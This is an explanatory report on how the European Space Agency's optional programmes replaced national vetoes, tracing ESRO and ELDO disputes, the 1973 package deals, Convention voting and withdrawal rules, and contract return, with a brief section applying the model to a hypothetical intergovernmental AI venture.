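# European Space Agency optional programmes as an alternative to vetoes in joint technology ventures

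## What problem are ESA's optional programmes meant to solve?

The European Space Agency (ESA) is an intergovernmental organisation, set up by a 1975 treaty, through which European states jointly fund and run space projects. Every member state must fund a common core of work, chiefly the science programme and basic activities such as technology research. Most of ESA's large projects are optional programmes, in which every member state takes part unless it formally declares itself not interested. A state that does not want to fund a rocket or a communications satellite can opt out while the others carry on.

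ESA's founders settled on optional programmes after a decade in which European governments had tried to build satellites and rockets together and had repeatedly blocked one another's budgets, cut their own contributions or threatened to leave.

### Five states and a satellite

Suppose five states are considering a joint satellite that costs 100 million euros, split equally at 20 million each. Four expect benefits worth 30 million euros each, and the fifth expects 12 million.

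Under unanimity, the project goes ahead only if all five states agree, so each state holds a veto, the power to stop a decision alone. The fifth state uses its veto and the satellite is not built. Under a simple majority, three votes are enough, so the project passes by four to one and the fifth state pays 20 million for something it values at 12 million. A supermajority rule requires more votes than a simple majority but fewer than unanimity. If the threshold is two-thirds, four of the five states must agree, so it takes two objectors to stop the project.

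The fifth state wants a veto because without one, its partners can spend its money. But if every state has a veto, five such projects, each unpopular with a different state, will all be blocked even though each has four supporters. This is gridlock, a failure to decide, or a long delay, because too many members can block. The table shows what a state gains or loses over the five projects, first if each state dislikes a different one, then if the same state dislikes them all.

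| Rule | Each state, when each dislikes one project | A state that dislikes all five |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0 | 0 |
| Simple majority | gains 32 million | loses 40 million |
| Right to stay out | gains 20 million | 0 |

In the last row, the four willing states pay 25 million each, and the state that stays out gets nothing from the project. The willing states do worse than under majority voting because they have lost a contributor. The attraction of the ESA model is that no state pays for a project it does not want.

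The result depends on the satellite being worth its full cost to the four. If each of them valued it at 24 million, it would be worth 108 million to all five together, more than its cost of 100 million. But it would be worth only 96 million to the four, so they would not build it alone. The fifth could then stop the project by staying out, just as it could with a veto.

### ESRO: a veto over the budget

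Europe's first two space bodies were the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which built scientific satellites, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which tried to build a rocket.

*A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000), the agency's official history, traces the veto in ESRO to a budget dispute at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members voted its budget by simple majority. By 1961 it was twice what the founders had planned, and the British government had failed to persuade its partners to accept a firm ceiling. Neither Britain nor France intended to repeat the experience. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who later became French president, wrote in December 1961 that only a veto could slow the growth of such spending.

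The two governments first proposed that spending decisions in ESRO should need a two-thirds majority that included every state paying more than 10% of the budget (France, West Germany, Italy and Britain). The Dutch objected that their contribution, though a small percentage, was a large sum for the Netherlands, and that its small share was no reason to restrict their say. Britain then proposed that spending ceilings be set by unanimity, but scientists on the preparatory commission worried that such a vote "could paralyse the working of the organisation".

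Britain largely got its way. The ESRO Convention of 1962 required all member states to agree, every third year, on the level of resources for the next three. Within that level, a two-thirds majority adopted each annual budget. A protocol also capped spending for the first eight years at 306 million accounting units, each worth one US dollar.

In December 1966 the members of the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) could not agree on a spending level for the next three years, and ESRO entered 1968 still without one. By then the expected cost of two satellites, TD-1 and TD-2, had at least doubled, and Italy, whose firms had little of the work on them, blocked the 1968 budget. The ESRO Convention allowed "special projects", so the new director general, Hermann Bondi, proposed making one of the satellites such a project, paid for by the states that wanted it. ESRO survived and eventually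 launched seven science satellites, about half the number it had planned, according to SpaceNews. The shortfall was partly due to the budget rules, but also to inexperience, as neither ESRO nor European industry had built satellites before and both badly underestimated the price.

### ELDO: one rocket and no way out

ELDO's difficulties were worse. Its rocket, Europa, had three stages from three countries. The first was the British Blue Streak, a converted missile, the second was the French Coralie, and the third was the German Astris. Italy was to supply a test satellite, Belgium and the Netherlands guidance and telemetry equipment, and Australia the launch range. ESA's *Fifty years since first ELDO launch* (2014) dates the first test flight, of Blue Streak alone, to 5 June 1964.

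Several states, including Austria, Denmark, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, had stayed out of ELDO from the start. According to Badenoch's *ESRO and ELDO*, the neutral countries among them worried that a rocket differs little from a missile, while others feared the cost. States could therefore already stay out, but only of the organisation as a whole. A member state that objected to the rocket was objecting to nearly everything ELDO did.

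Britain was in that position by 1966. It was paying 38.79% of the budget, and because its own stage already worked, most of its future payments would go to developing the French and German ones. The estimated cost had more than doubled, and the British minister Fred Mulley argued that the finished rocket would be obsolescent beside American ones. Britain had also lost its political motive, since de Gaulle had vetoed its entry to the Common Market in 1963. It announced that it would stop paying beyond its existing commitments. Its partners replied that the ELDO Convention obliged it to finish what it had started, but then negotiated at ministerial sessions in June and July 1966, and Britain stayed with its share cut to 27%. West Germany's share rose from about 22% to 27% and Italy's from under 10% to 12%, while France, Belgium and the Netherlands covered the rest.

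Any finance ministry could see that threatening to leave worked. Two years later costs had overrun again, and ELDO adopted an austerity plan that cancelled much of Italy's satellite work. Italy now had a grievance too, and in December 1968 both Britain and Italy refused to approve the next year's budget.

The ELDO Convention allowed a member to avoid paying for a "further programme" by declaring itself "not interested". Britain and Italy claimed that the revised plan was such a programme, while France and Germany, which had drawn it up, regarded it as the existing one. The members therefore had an opt-out but could not agree on where one programme ended and the next began, and they still had to vote together on a single budget. ELDO was funded in monthly instalments until April 1969, when Britain agreed to a fixed payment of £11 million, Italy got a reduction of about 10 million accounting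 units, and the other members covered the difference.

Divided management, as well as the voting rules, contributed to ELDO's problems. Each government managed its own part of the rocket, and ELDO's staff had little authority over the contractors. After Europa's last failure, in November 1971, an investigating commission found that wiring in the third stage broke elementary rules and that no firm took responsibility for it. ESA's website, as SpaceNews quoted it, describes ELDO's 1960s as a story of "technological failure, cost overruns and political dispute".

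### The two package deals

The whole effort nearly ended in 1970. Belgium, France and West Germany wanted a complete programme of science, applications (satellites for practical uses such as communications and weather forecasting) and launchers. Britain would not pay for launchers. In November the three said they would go ahead by themselves if necessary. France then told the ESRO Council that it would veto the next three-year budget and leave ESRO in 1972 unless the others met its terms. Britain and Sweden threatened to leave as well. One of the French demands was that ESRO keep separate accounts for each project, which is notable given the muddle in ELDO.

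The chairman of the ESRO Council, Giampiero Puppi, spent the first half of 1971 looking for a compromise, and the members adopted one that December. Scientific satellites became mandatory, with at least 27 million accounting units a year. That was the French figure; most delegations had wanted 35 million, and the scientists more than 40. Applications programmes became optional, but Britain, France, Italy and West Germany promised to treat them as if they were mandatory and to guarantee 70 million a year between them from 1974 to 1980. According to Krige and Russo, the promise reassured small states that a large one would not drop out and leave them with the bill. The first European bargain built on optional participation thus worked partly because the biggest payers gave up some of their freedom to opt out.

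Europe's launcher policy was still unsettled in late 1972, and the three largest governments wanted different things. France wanted an independent rocket. The United States had attached conditions to launching Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, and some in Paris concluded that Europe could not rely on American launchers. West Germany had lost enthusiasm for a European rocket and preferred to work with NASA on a laboratory, later called Spacelab, that would fly inside the Space Shuttle. NASA needed an answer by 15 August 1973. Britain had little interest in the rocket and in 1973 proposed a maritime satellite, Marots.

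Two offers made an agreement possible. Michael Heseltine, the British minister, suggested a single agency in which states could join each programme at whatever level they liked, instead of in proportion to national income. France offered to lead the project for the rocket that became Ariane, pay most of the cost and carry the development risk, if its partners contributed about 40%.

Ministers met in Brussels on 31 July 1973, with two weeks left before NASA's deadline. The Italian government could not yet commit itself to any figure. The chairman, the Belgian minister Charles Hanin, suspended the meeting, took each delegation aside and asked for the most it could pay. There was still a gap, so the ministers assigned it to a budget line for "Italy and others" and signed at five in the morning. These are the shares as Krige and Russo give them:

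| State | Rocket (Ariane) | Spacelab | Marots |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 62.5% | 10% | 15% |
| West Germany | DM 320 million, half of it after a review | 52.55% | 20% |
| Britain | 11.25 million accounting units | 6.3% | 56% |
| Belgium | 5% | 4.2% | 1% |
| Netherlands | 1% | 2% | none |
| Spain | 2% | 2.8% | none |
| Switzerland | 1.15% | 1.05% | none |
| Denmark | 0.5% | none | none |
| Italy and others | 6% | 21.1% | 8% |

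Each of the three large states led the project it cared about and paid more than half of its cost, with France paying close to two-thirds. The smaller states chose which projects to join. The three leaders also paid into each other's projects, as the table shows. Hanin recalled that each country refused to join the others' projects unless they accepted its own. Britain had made its money for the rocket conditional on French money for Marots. No government could now forbid a project, but each could still withhold a contribution that the project needed, and governments used this to bargain hard.

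### From bargain to treaty

Ten governments signed the Convention on 30 May 1975, and Ireland followed on 31 December. It entered into force on 30 October 1980, the day France ratified it (ESA, 2010).

The Convention made permanent the package deals' split between mandatory and optional activities. Article V, as printed in the United Nations' *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1983), makes the science programme, education, studies of future projects and technological research mandatory for all members. Launchers and satellites outside the science programme are optional. All members take part in optional activities by default, "apart from those that formally declare themselves not interested", wording close to what Britain and Italy had used in the ELDO dispute.

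Members must still agree unanimously on how much money the mandatory activities receive, which is roughly the control that Britain won in 1962, though a majority decides what those activities contain. For optional programmes, the Convention replaced a single member's power to block them with a right to opt out.

Diplomats and political scientists use the term "variable geometry" for this kind of arrangement, in which different groups of members take part in different projects of one organisation. Under the 1973 deal, Denmark pledged money only to the rocket, while France pledged to all three projects.

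### The question for a joint AI venture

A joint AI venture is an organisation through which several states fund and govern shared AI development. Its members could easily disagree as the space ministers did. Some might want a frontier project, an attempt to build models at least as capable as any that exist, while others might want only shared computing centres or safety research. Unanimity would let any one member stop the frontier project, and majority voting would make reluctant members pay for it. Under the ESA model, the willing members would pay for it and the rest would stay out.

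The right to stay out can plausibly replace a veto for a state that objects to the cost of a project, but some states object to the technology itself. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of ELDO partly because its rocket looked too much like a missile. Staying out spared them the cost and the association, but it gave them no power over whether their neighbours built the rocket. A government that fears what a finished AI system might do, including to its own citizens, would be in the same position.

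## Who decides what under the ESA Convention?

Every member state has one vote in the Council, ESA's governing body, which meets as delegates or, less often, as ministers. The number of votes a decision needs depends on its subject. A single state cannot stop its partners from running a project, but it can stop them from raising the common budget, admitting a new member or amending the Convention. Most of the rules on optional programmes are in Annex III of the Convention, which ESA publishes in the version in force since January 2010.

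### Mandatory activities

ESA's mandatory activities need a unanimous vote only on their funding, which the Council sets for five years at a time. Under Article XI, a majority of all member states can approve the content of these activities, and two-thirds must agree to change that decision later. Each year's general budget also needs the approval of two-thirds of all member states.

ESA had 23 members in 2025, so twelve votes were enough to approve a plan of research, and the other eleven states had to help pay for it. The Council delegates the science programme to a Science Programme Committee, which the Convention requires it to set up. A government that opposes a particular space probe therefore cannot stop it alone. It could refuse to approve a level of resources high enough to pay for the probe, but that would also leave less money for every other mission.

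The five-year periods overlap. Towards the end of the third year, the Council reviews the position and sets the level of resources for a new five-year period, which starts when the third year ends. For example, if the members agree on a level for 2026 to 2030, they should agree on one for 2029 to 2033 in late 2028. If they fail, the old decision still covers 2029 and 2030. ESRO had no such overlap when its members deadlocked in December 1966.

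Under Article XIII, each state contributes in proportion to its average national income over the latest three years with available figures, up to 25% of the total. A two-thirds majority of the members adopts this scale and can temporarily reduce a state's share if its circumstances justify it. Every member also contributes to ESA's fixed common costs, however few optional programmes it joins.

### How an optional programme starts

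A programme begins as a proposal, which the chair of the Council sends to all members. The Council must then accept it by a majority of all member states, not only those present and voting, so a state that abstains or is absent makes acceptance harder.

States that do not intend to join a programme also vote on whether to accept it. Article XI denies non-participants a vote only on an "accepted" programme, and the Council has not yet accepted anything at this stage. With 23 members, a project that five rich states would happily fund alone still needs seven more votes to become an ESA programme. According to ESA's *The European Space Agency as a mechanism and an actor* (2018), a paper by the agency's lawyers for a United Nations committee, the Council checks at this point that the programme's scope and objectives fit the Convention. However, the Convention does not limit the grounds on which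 a state may vote no, so the vote could conceivably also serve as a safety check.

After a programme is accepted, any member that does not intend to take part has three months to "formally declare that it is not interested". A state that makes no declaration becomes a participating State and must help pay for the programme. ESA's *Funding* describes optional programmes as being of interest to only some members. This fairly describes the practice, but the legal default is that every member takes part.

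Annex III gives states a second way out, which weakens the default of participation. The participating States next draw up a Declaration setting out the programme's terms. A state that cannot accept those terms by the deadline in the Declaration ceases to be a participating State. Silence therefore brings a government into the negotiations but does not by itself commit it to contributing money.

Governments now usually commit themselves by pledging a stated sum, called a subscription, at a ministerial meeting of the Council. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) records the pledges ministers made in Bremen in November 2025. Its table for the exploration programme shows 90 million euros for Hungary and leaves Romania's line blank. Norway made all its new pledges subject to confirmation by the end of the year, and Belgium made some of its own subject to confirmation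 by the end of January.

### The Declaration

A Declaration must set out the programme's phases, timing, financial envelope (the total budget planned for the programme or one phase) and scale of contributions, and the length and size of the first binding commitment. The participating States send it to the Council for information only, but the Council approves the accompanying implementing rules because ESA's staff will have to run the programme under them.

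ESA's lawyers regard each Declaration as an international agreement among the participating States. The Dutch parliament took the same view in 1984 and concluded that the government could accept new Declarations without asking again, because they carry out a treaty that parliament had already approved. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europees Ruimte Agentschap* (1990), an issue of the Dutch treaty series, records this and reprints the Declarations for the Ariane-5 rocket and for Hermes, a crewed spaceplane that Ariane-5 was to launch.

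The participating States share the cost of an optional programme by national income, with the same 25% ceiling as in the mandatory activities. Each must pay at least a quarter of its percentage for the mandatory activities, so a state that funds 8% of those would owe at least 2% of any programme it joined. Participants can set these rules aside by unanimous agreement. France took 47.93% of the Ariane-5 preparatory programme, and Britain 0.41%.

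The Convention does not set how much money must be subscribed before work starts, but Declarations often do. The Ariane-5 development programme could begin once subscriptions reached 80% of the envelope, and then only on the scale that the subscriptions allowed. They reached 80% on 11 February 1988, so the other participants did not have to wait for Italy, which subscribed on 23 April. The threshold for the Hermes preparatory programme was 70%, and West Germany's subscription on 25 November 1986 brought the programme into force the same day.

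Subscriptions can also exceed the envelope. In Bremen, the participating States agreed in advance that a programme's envelope would rise to match pledges up to 20% above it. InCubed, a scheme for commercial Earth observation products, attracted 92.6 million euros against an envelope of 60 million, so its participants had to decide separately on the surplus.

### Yearly budgets and new phases

Once a programme is running, a two-thirds majority of the participating States adopts its budget each year, within the financial envelope. Each State has one vote, whatever it pays. Twelve States had joined the Ariane-5 development programme by 1989, so a budget needed eight votes and any five States could hold it up.

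Contributions affect voting only when the participants decide whether to start a new phase or end the programme. Both decisions need a double majority, meaning two-thirds of the participating States, which must also provide at least two-thirds of the contributions.

Dividing a programme into phases lets governments commit in steps. The Hermes development programme had a financial envelope of 4,429.4 million accounting units, ESA's currency at the time, but only the 530 million for phase 1 was a firm commitment. The participants were to decide on phase 2, the full development work, before the end of 1990, after ESA reported on the results of phase 1 and what they implied for the cost.

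If a vote on a new phase fails, the states that still want to go on may agree among themselves how to do so, and report to the Council. The rest may leave. If the vote passes, Annex III gives the states that opposed it no right to withdraw on that ground. On this reading, the right to stay out protects a government when a programme begins, but after that up to a third of the participants can end up in a phase they opposed.

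The Ariane-5 Declaration was more generous, in effect letting states opt out of parts of an optional programme. It divided development into "slices", and no state had to take part in a slice it had not agreed to join, or pay more because others went ahead with it. The states that wanted an additional slice would agree unanimously on its financial envelope and their contributions.

The participating states also changed from one programme to the next. Britain had subscribed to the Ariane-5 preparatory programme but is not on the list of states that subscribed to development, while Austria joined only for development. A state that left after the preparatory programme was to help transfer its results to firms in the countries that continued. A state that joined late had to pay its share of the earlier spending that ESA leaves out when it calculates how much work each country's industry has received.

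### Leaving a programme

Annex III settles the question that divided ELDO in 1966, whether a state may stop paying when costs rise sharply. A participating State may withdraw because of rising costs only if the cumulative overrun exceeds 20% of the envelope. If one does, the others decide how to carry on without it. Changes in the general price level do not count towards the 20%, since a separate procedure adjusts the envelope for them.

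Many programmes include an early project definition phase, in which engineers work out the design in detail. When it ends, the participating States reassess the cost, and any of them may leave if the new estimate is more than 20% above the original envelope. Later overruns are measured against the revised envelope if there has been such a reassessment, and otherwise against the initial one. The wording appears to allow two successive increases of just under 20%, which together could raise a programme's cost by almost 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44) without giving any State the right to leave.

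ESA can also ask participants for the 20%. When they combined the Ariane-5 preparatory programme with the development programme, they allowed ESA to call up about 124 million accounting units more, 20% of the preparatory envelope of 618 million, to pay for overruns on the earlier work. A finance ministry that joins an optional programme should therefore treat its subscription as the lower end of what it may have to pay.

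A state that withdraws keeps the rights it has already acquired, but it still owes its share of the contracts that the participants have authorised for the current phase. Suppose a state pays 10% of a programme with an envelope of 1,000 million euros. The approved budgets allow ESA to sign contracts worth 300 million, and ESA has paid out 120 million of that. The state has contributed 12 million and still owes 18 million, due as the remaining bills arrive. It owes nothing towards the other 700 million. However, the participating States may agree unanimously in the Declaration that any state that leaves must pay its full share of the initial envelope. This state would then owe 88 million on top of the 12 million it has already paid.

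A member state can also leave ESA altogether by notifying the French government. Its membership and its participation in every programme end at the close of the following financial year, but it remains liable for its share of existing contracts. A government that has no right to withdraw from a rocket programme over a 15% cost overrun can therefore still end its participation by leaving ESA.

The participants can end a programme early by the double majority described above. ESA owns the satellites and equipment on their behalf, and the Council decides on any transfer of ownership.

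### What a state that stays out can still vote on

Once the Council has accepted a programme, under Article XI members that have not joined it cannot vote on questions that concern "exclusively" that programme. The same rule applies in the programme boards, the committees that follow each field of work for the Council, unless all the participating States decide to let non-participants vote. Under the Council's Rules of Procedure, a majority of the participating States is a quorum for a meeting on their programme.

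Much depends on the word "exclusively", which the Convention does not define. All members clearly keep a say on some questions about a programme. If participants want to switch to a different rocket from the one they named when the Council accepted their programme, Article VIII sends the change back to the Council under the same rules as the original acceptance, so all members vote again. The whole Council may also rank programmes by priority. The rules for transferring technology developed through ESA to countries outside it are adopted by two-thirds of all members, so a state has some influence over where a programme's products may go even if it never paid for them. ESA says its Industrial Policy Committee authorises individual transfers, but non-participants would presumably lose their vote there too if a transfer concerned only one optional programme.

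If states disagree about who decides what under the Convention and the Council cannot settle the dispute, any party can take it to arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the tribunal's decision is final.

A country outside ESA can have more say over an optional programme than a member state that does not take part in it. Article XIV allows non-member states to join optional programmes, and the arrangements may give them a vote in the Council on matters that concern only those programmes. Canada has worked with ESA for decades under a series of agreements, and in Bremen it pledged 75 million euros to the exploration programme.

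### Where one state can still say no

These decisions still need the consent of every member or, in the last row, of one particular member:

| Decision | What it needs | Where the rule stands |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year funding level of the mandatory activities | Unanimous vote | Article XI |
| Admission of a new member | Unanimous vote | Article XXII |
| Cooperation with non-member governments or other international organisations | Unanimous vote | Article XIV |
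| Changes to the Convention or to Annex I, on privileges and immunities | Acceptance by every member government | Article XVI |
| Changes to the other Annexes | Unanimous vote | Article XVI |
| A new scale of contributions outside the three-yearly review | Unanimous vote | Article XIII |
| Rules for coordinating national space programmes | Unanimous vote | Article V |
| New objectives for industrial policy | Unanimous vote | Article VII |
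| Barring a firm from a field of contracts on industrial policy grounds | Agreement of the firm's own state | Annex V |

The right to stay out of programmes rests on Article V and Annex III, and the veto over amendments protects it, so twenty-two states could not abolish it if the twenty-third wanted to keep it. Unanimity has not prevented all changes to the text. ESA's edition lists four amending decisions between 1995 and 2009, all of which changed Annexes rather than the main articles.

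Article XIV requires a unanimous vote of all members before ESA cooperates with a non-member. Two-thirds of the participating States then settle the details of that country's part in their programme. The unanimity rule seems to let a member that stayed out of an optional programme keep a foreign partner out of it, even though that member had no power to stop the programme itself. The participants might answer that such a partnership concerns only their programme, and the text does not clearly settle which reading is right. The Council uses these powers regularly. In June 2026, according to ESA (2026), the Council extended the agreement with India's space agency to January 2032 and widened it to include human and robotic exploration.

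A state loses its vote, and with it any veto, if its arrears exceed its contributions for the current year. The Council then leaves it out when determining whether a decision is unanimous. Two-thirds of the members can restore the vote if they accept that the arrears were beyond the state's control. An abstention, by contrast, seems to block a decision that requires unanimity. The Rules of Procedure disregard abstentions only in decisions by simple majority of the states present and voting, so, if the rules are read literally, a government that abstained on the admission of a new member would block it.

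### National projects

Annex IV covers projects that governments start on their own. Its stated objective is that each member should open any new civil space project to the others, within ESA. The state must notify the Director General, the head of ESA's staff, before detailed project definition begins. The notice should come early enough for other members to take on a significant share of the work. The state must also explain how it plans to manage the project, and must use its "best endeavours" to accommodate reasonable offers if the parties can agree on how to divide the cost and the work.

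The procedure worked best with Hermes, a crewed spaceplane. In January 1985 the Council took note of France's decision to build it and invited France to keep ESA informed, with a view to making it an optional programme. France proposed opening the project to its partners, the Council accepted a preparatory programme in June 1986, and by January 1987 thirteen countries, including Canada, had subscribed.

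But the duties are light and cover only civil projects. Article III lets a state withhold information it obtained outside ESA if sharing it would harm the state's security. A member must inform the agency about projects with countries outside ESA only to the extent that it judges this would not harm the project. No article requires a government to get permission for a project or to give up one that its partners dislike. Taiatu, Ferrazzani and colleagues point out in *ESA Law* that the Convention gives ESA no direct regulatory power over its members. Even if every state had a veto over every ESA programme, a member with enough money could still build the same thing at home.

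## How much influence does a larger contribution buy?

A larger contribution does not give a state more votes in the ESA Council. The size of contributions formally counts only in the double majority needed to start a new phase of a programme or end the programme early. A large contributor gets most of its influence from choosing which projects to fund, from the chance to lead a programme, and from ESA's effort to place contracts with its firms in proportion to what it pays.

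### The double majority in numbers

The European Launcher Challenge supports five new rockets that European companies are developing. In November 2025, ten states subscribed 902.16 million euros to it. The amounts below come from ESA's final subscription tables.

| State | Million euros | Share | Rockets it chose to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 363.46 | 40.3% | Almost all to RFA One and Spectrum |
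| France | 179.00 | 19.8% | MAIA |
| Spain | 169.00 | 18.7% | MIURA |
| Britain | 144.00 | 16.0% | Prime and RFA One, but most not yet assigned |
| Norway | 29.80 | 3.3% | Spectrum, with some not yet assigned |
| Denmark | 8.00 | 0.9% | Prime |
| Austria | 3.80 | 0.4% | Spectrum |
| Portugal | 3.40 | 0.4% | Almost all to Prime |
| Switzerland | 1.50 | 0.2% | MAIA, with some not yet assigned |
| Czech Republic | 0.20 | 0.02% | Half to Prime, half not yet assigned |

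With ten participants, a new phase needs seven votes, and the states in favour must also provide two-thirds of the money, or 601.44 million euros. Germany is the only state that can stop a new phase alone, because the other nine provide 538.70 million. If France voted no, the others would still provide 723.16 million. France would need Spain or Britain to vote no as well, since any two of those three provide more than a third of the money.

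Small contributors can also block a decision by voting together, because a minimum number of states must approve it. Austria, Portugal, Switzerland and the Czech Republic together pledged 8.9 million euros, about 1% of the total, but if all four vote no, only six states remain, one short of the seven needed. Germany, France, Spain and Britain provide 95% of the money but still need the votes of three smaller states.

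A state can block a phase alone only if it pays more than a third of the total, which means more than half of what all the others pay together. Germany passed that point at about 269 million euros. France would have had to pledge about 362 million, twice what it did. The standard scale stops at 25%, so a state gets this veto only by volunteering to pay more. In ESA's part of Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, the largest contribution is Germany's 29.7%, so no state could block a phase alone. In Moonlight, a programme for communication and navigation services around the Moon, Italy has pledged 55% of the money and Britain 36%, so either could block a phase alone.

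Each participating state has one vote on a programme's yearly budget, however much it contributes, so Britain and the six smallest contributors could in principle adopt one for the Launcher Challenge against the votes of Germany, France and Spain, which provide 79% of the money. The seven could not exceed the agreed financial envelope, but they could decide how much of it ESA spends that year.

These calculations use the Convention's default rules, but a programme's participants may have agreed on others. Under Annex III, ESA's ordinary voting rules apply only where neither the Annex nor the programme's implementing rules set a specific rule. It is less clear whether implementing rules could change the double majority, because the Annex itself sets it. Lafferranderie (1995), then ESA's legal adviser, observed in *The European Space Agency – Present and Future* that Declarations tended to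 create special regimes that departed from the agency's normal rules. Lafferranderie also asked whether one vote per state still suited optional programmes, and raised the possibility that ESA could change the rule for them without amending the Convention.

ESA's table lists no phases for the Launcher Challenge, so its participants may never vote on a new phase. They could still vote on ending the programme early, but Germany's share is large enough that the others could not close it without German consent.

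### What a blocked vote achieves

Since the willing states may carry on after a failed vote, the effect of a veto depends on how much money leaves with the states that cast it. If the four smallest payers blocked a new phase of the Launcher Challenge, the other six could carry on with 99% of the funding. If Germany blocked it, the other nine would lose 40% of the funding. Only Germany's veto would give the remaining states a strong reason to negotiate, even though both vetoes count the same under the voting rule.

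Even so, most of the damage from a German refusal would fall on German firms. Germany assigned 98% of its contribution to two German rockets, RFA One and Spectrum, which together would lose about 90% of their funding. Germany has a formal veto over a phase that includes the French rocket MAIA, but little financial leverage over MAIA itself, which would lose only 4.2 million of its 184.2 million euros.

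A large contributor has more leverage when everyone funds the same thing. In Bremen, twelve states subscribed 1,020.58 million euros to a programme supporting the operation of Ariane 6, Europe's heavy rocket. France pledged 52.6% of it. If France refused to continue, the other eleven would have 484 million euros to support a rocket they cannot easily divide into national parts. They would probably accept a good deal of French direction before trying to continue without France.

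### Choosing what to fund

A state can often get what it wants without a vote, by deciding where its subscription goes. France put its whole Launcher Challenge pledge into MAIA, and Spain put all of its pledge into the Spanish MIURA. Britain left 112.3 million of its 144 million euros unassigned, which presumably gives it something to bargain with.

Sometimes a government pays for part of a programme entirely by itself. Spain, for example, subscribed all 325.01 million euros of ESCA+, a component of the new Earth observation programme European Resilience from Space. Thirty years earlier, Lafferranderie described participants using slices, like those of Ariane-5, in a similar way. Each slice had its own additional Declaration, which sometimes only one state signed. This spared the participants from asking the Council to accept a new programme, but it left ESA with a growing number of budgets,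 each with its own rules on management and the distribution of work.

A sole funder has complete control over whether its component goes ahead, but it gives up the main advantage of a joint programme, which is sharing the cost. A state with less money has fewer options. The Czech Republic's 0.2 million euros could not determine whether any of the five rockets went ahead.

### Leading a programme

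In the 1973 package deal, France, West Germany and Britain each led the project it paid the most for. The Convention does not mention lead states, but it gives governments several ways to create them. Article VI allows national institutions to carry out parts of ESA's programmes. Under Annex IV, a government that opens a national project to its partners proposes how to manage it and may attach conditions to the work others receive.

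A Declaration can also assign management tasks to a national body. According to Lafferranderie, some delegations complained in the 1990s that this practice was dismantling the agency. Governments had also begun to deliver equipment instead of cash, which reduced ESA's role in running the programmes. A state that supplies the hardware and the managers has much influence over a design, even if it has only one of ten votes on the budget.

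The ESA Convention limits what a leader can keep for itself. Under Article IX, any member that helped fund a programme, however little it paid, may obtain the programme's products for its own purposes if it covers the cost of its order. Article III also requires ESA to share the inventions and technical data from its contracts with all participants.

### Geographical return

ESA places contracts in a state roughly in proportion to what that state pays, a practice called geographical return. The return coefficient in Annex V measures this by dividing a state's percentage share of the value of all ESA contracts placed in member states by its percentage share of all contributions. Ideally, every state has a coefficient of 1.

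Suppose the members contribute 1,000 million euros, of which ESA spends 900 million on contracts. A state that pays 100 million provides 10% of the contributions. If its firms win contracts worth 63 million, they have 7% of the contract value, so the state's coefficient is 0.7. They would need 90 million for a coefficient of 1. Even then the state would get back less than it paid, because ESA has other costs. The calculation also weights contracts by technological interest, so routine work counts less towards a state's target than advanced engineering of the same value.

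The Council formally reviews the distribution of contracts every five years, with an interim review before the end of the third year. It sets a minimum coefficient, which cannot be below 0.8. When a state seems likely to fall below the minimum, the Director General must propose a remedy, which takes precedence over ESA's normal rules for placing contracts. Ministers later raised the minimum to 0.9 and then 0.95 for limited periods, according to Lafferranderie. The Convention applies the minimum to each state's overall record, but in practice governments also seek a coefficient of 1 in every optional programme they join. Lafferranderie called this an impossible task and added that states with a surplus sometimes have to contribute for the benefit of those with a deficit.

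Geographical return gives a large contributor a large amount of work, and therefore a say in which firms acquire which skills. But it is worth as much per euro to a small contributor, whereas under the double majority a state has no veto of its own until its contribution passes a third of the total. Geographical return also affects how much governments offer. Lafferranderie wrote that a state's interest in a programme, and the size of its contribution, depended largely on the contracts it expected. As a result, contributions were moving further and further from the scale based on national income.

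The best argument for the practice is probably that it supports jobs at home. Under optional participation a finance ministry needs a reason to pay, and parliaments understand that one. Lafferranderie credited the principle with a decisive role in building up European space industry, and said that ESA's contracts had taught firms to work together.

The drawback is that ESA cannot always choose the best offer. Suppose a firm in one state bids 10 million euros for a component and a firm in another bids 12 million. If the second state is well short of its share, ESA may have to pay the extra 2 million, or divide the work between the two firms and pay for the coordination. Article VII requires the agency to use competitive bidding, except where that would be incompatible with its other industrial aims, which include a fair distribution of work. Lafferranderie reported that critics inside ESA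 thought geographical return added to costs, while critics outside it objected that it restricted competition. The paper does not estimate the additional cost.

Earmarked subscriptions can constrain ESA even more. If two of the five rockets in the Launcher Challenge turned out to be much better than the rest, ESA could not simply move French or Spanish money to them.

### EUMETSAT: weighted votes with a cap

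EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, works closely with ESA but treats its large contributors differently. ESA develops the first satellite of a new type, and EUMETSAT is responsible for buying the later ones. *Recent Developments in EUMETSAT* (Thiem, 1995) reports that EUMETSAT regarded industrial return as contrary to its objectives. It bought through open international tenders, with fixed prices and penalties for delay, and Thiem described the results as very satisfactory. Thiem was EUMETSAT's head of administration, so this was not an independent assessment. EUMETSAT also had an easier job, because ESA and its contractors had already dealt with the uncertainties of building a prototype. The comparison suggests that geographical return raises costs, but it cannot show by how much.

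EUMETSAT gives large contributors weighted votes instead of guaranteed contracts. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation* (2017), measures to carry out an optional programme need the support of states that provide two-thirds of the contributions and make up one-third of the participating States voting. No state's weight can exceed 30%, even if it pays more. Thiem explained the rule as a compromise between large contributors, who wanted influence to match their payments, and small ones, who feared being dominated. These rules came into force in November 2000, after all members had ratified them.

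If the Launcher Challenge used EUMETSAT's rule, Germany, France, Spain and Britain could take every routine decision without the other six. Germany's weight would fall from 40.3% to 30%, but the Convention does not specify what happens to the remaining 10.3 points, so Germany might or might not keep its veto. If EUMETSAT scaled up the other nine states' weights to fill the gap, the nine would have 70% and could outvote Germany. If the points disappeared, the nine would keep their 59.7% and Germany would keep its veto. That share is less than two-thirds of the full total, and about a tenth of a percentage point short of two-thirds of the reduced total. The participants may settle such questions for each programme, since EUMETSAT's (2026) list of programme documents includes a "Voting Coefficient" for both Jason-2 and Jason-3, two satellites that measure sea level.

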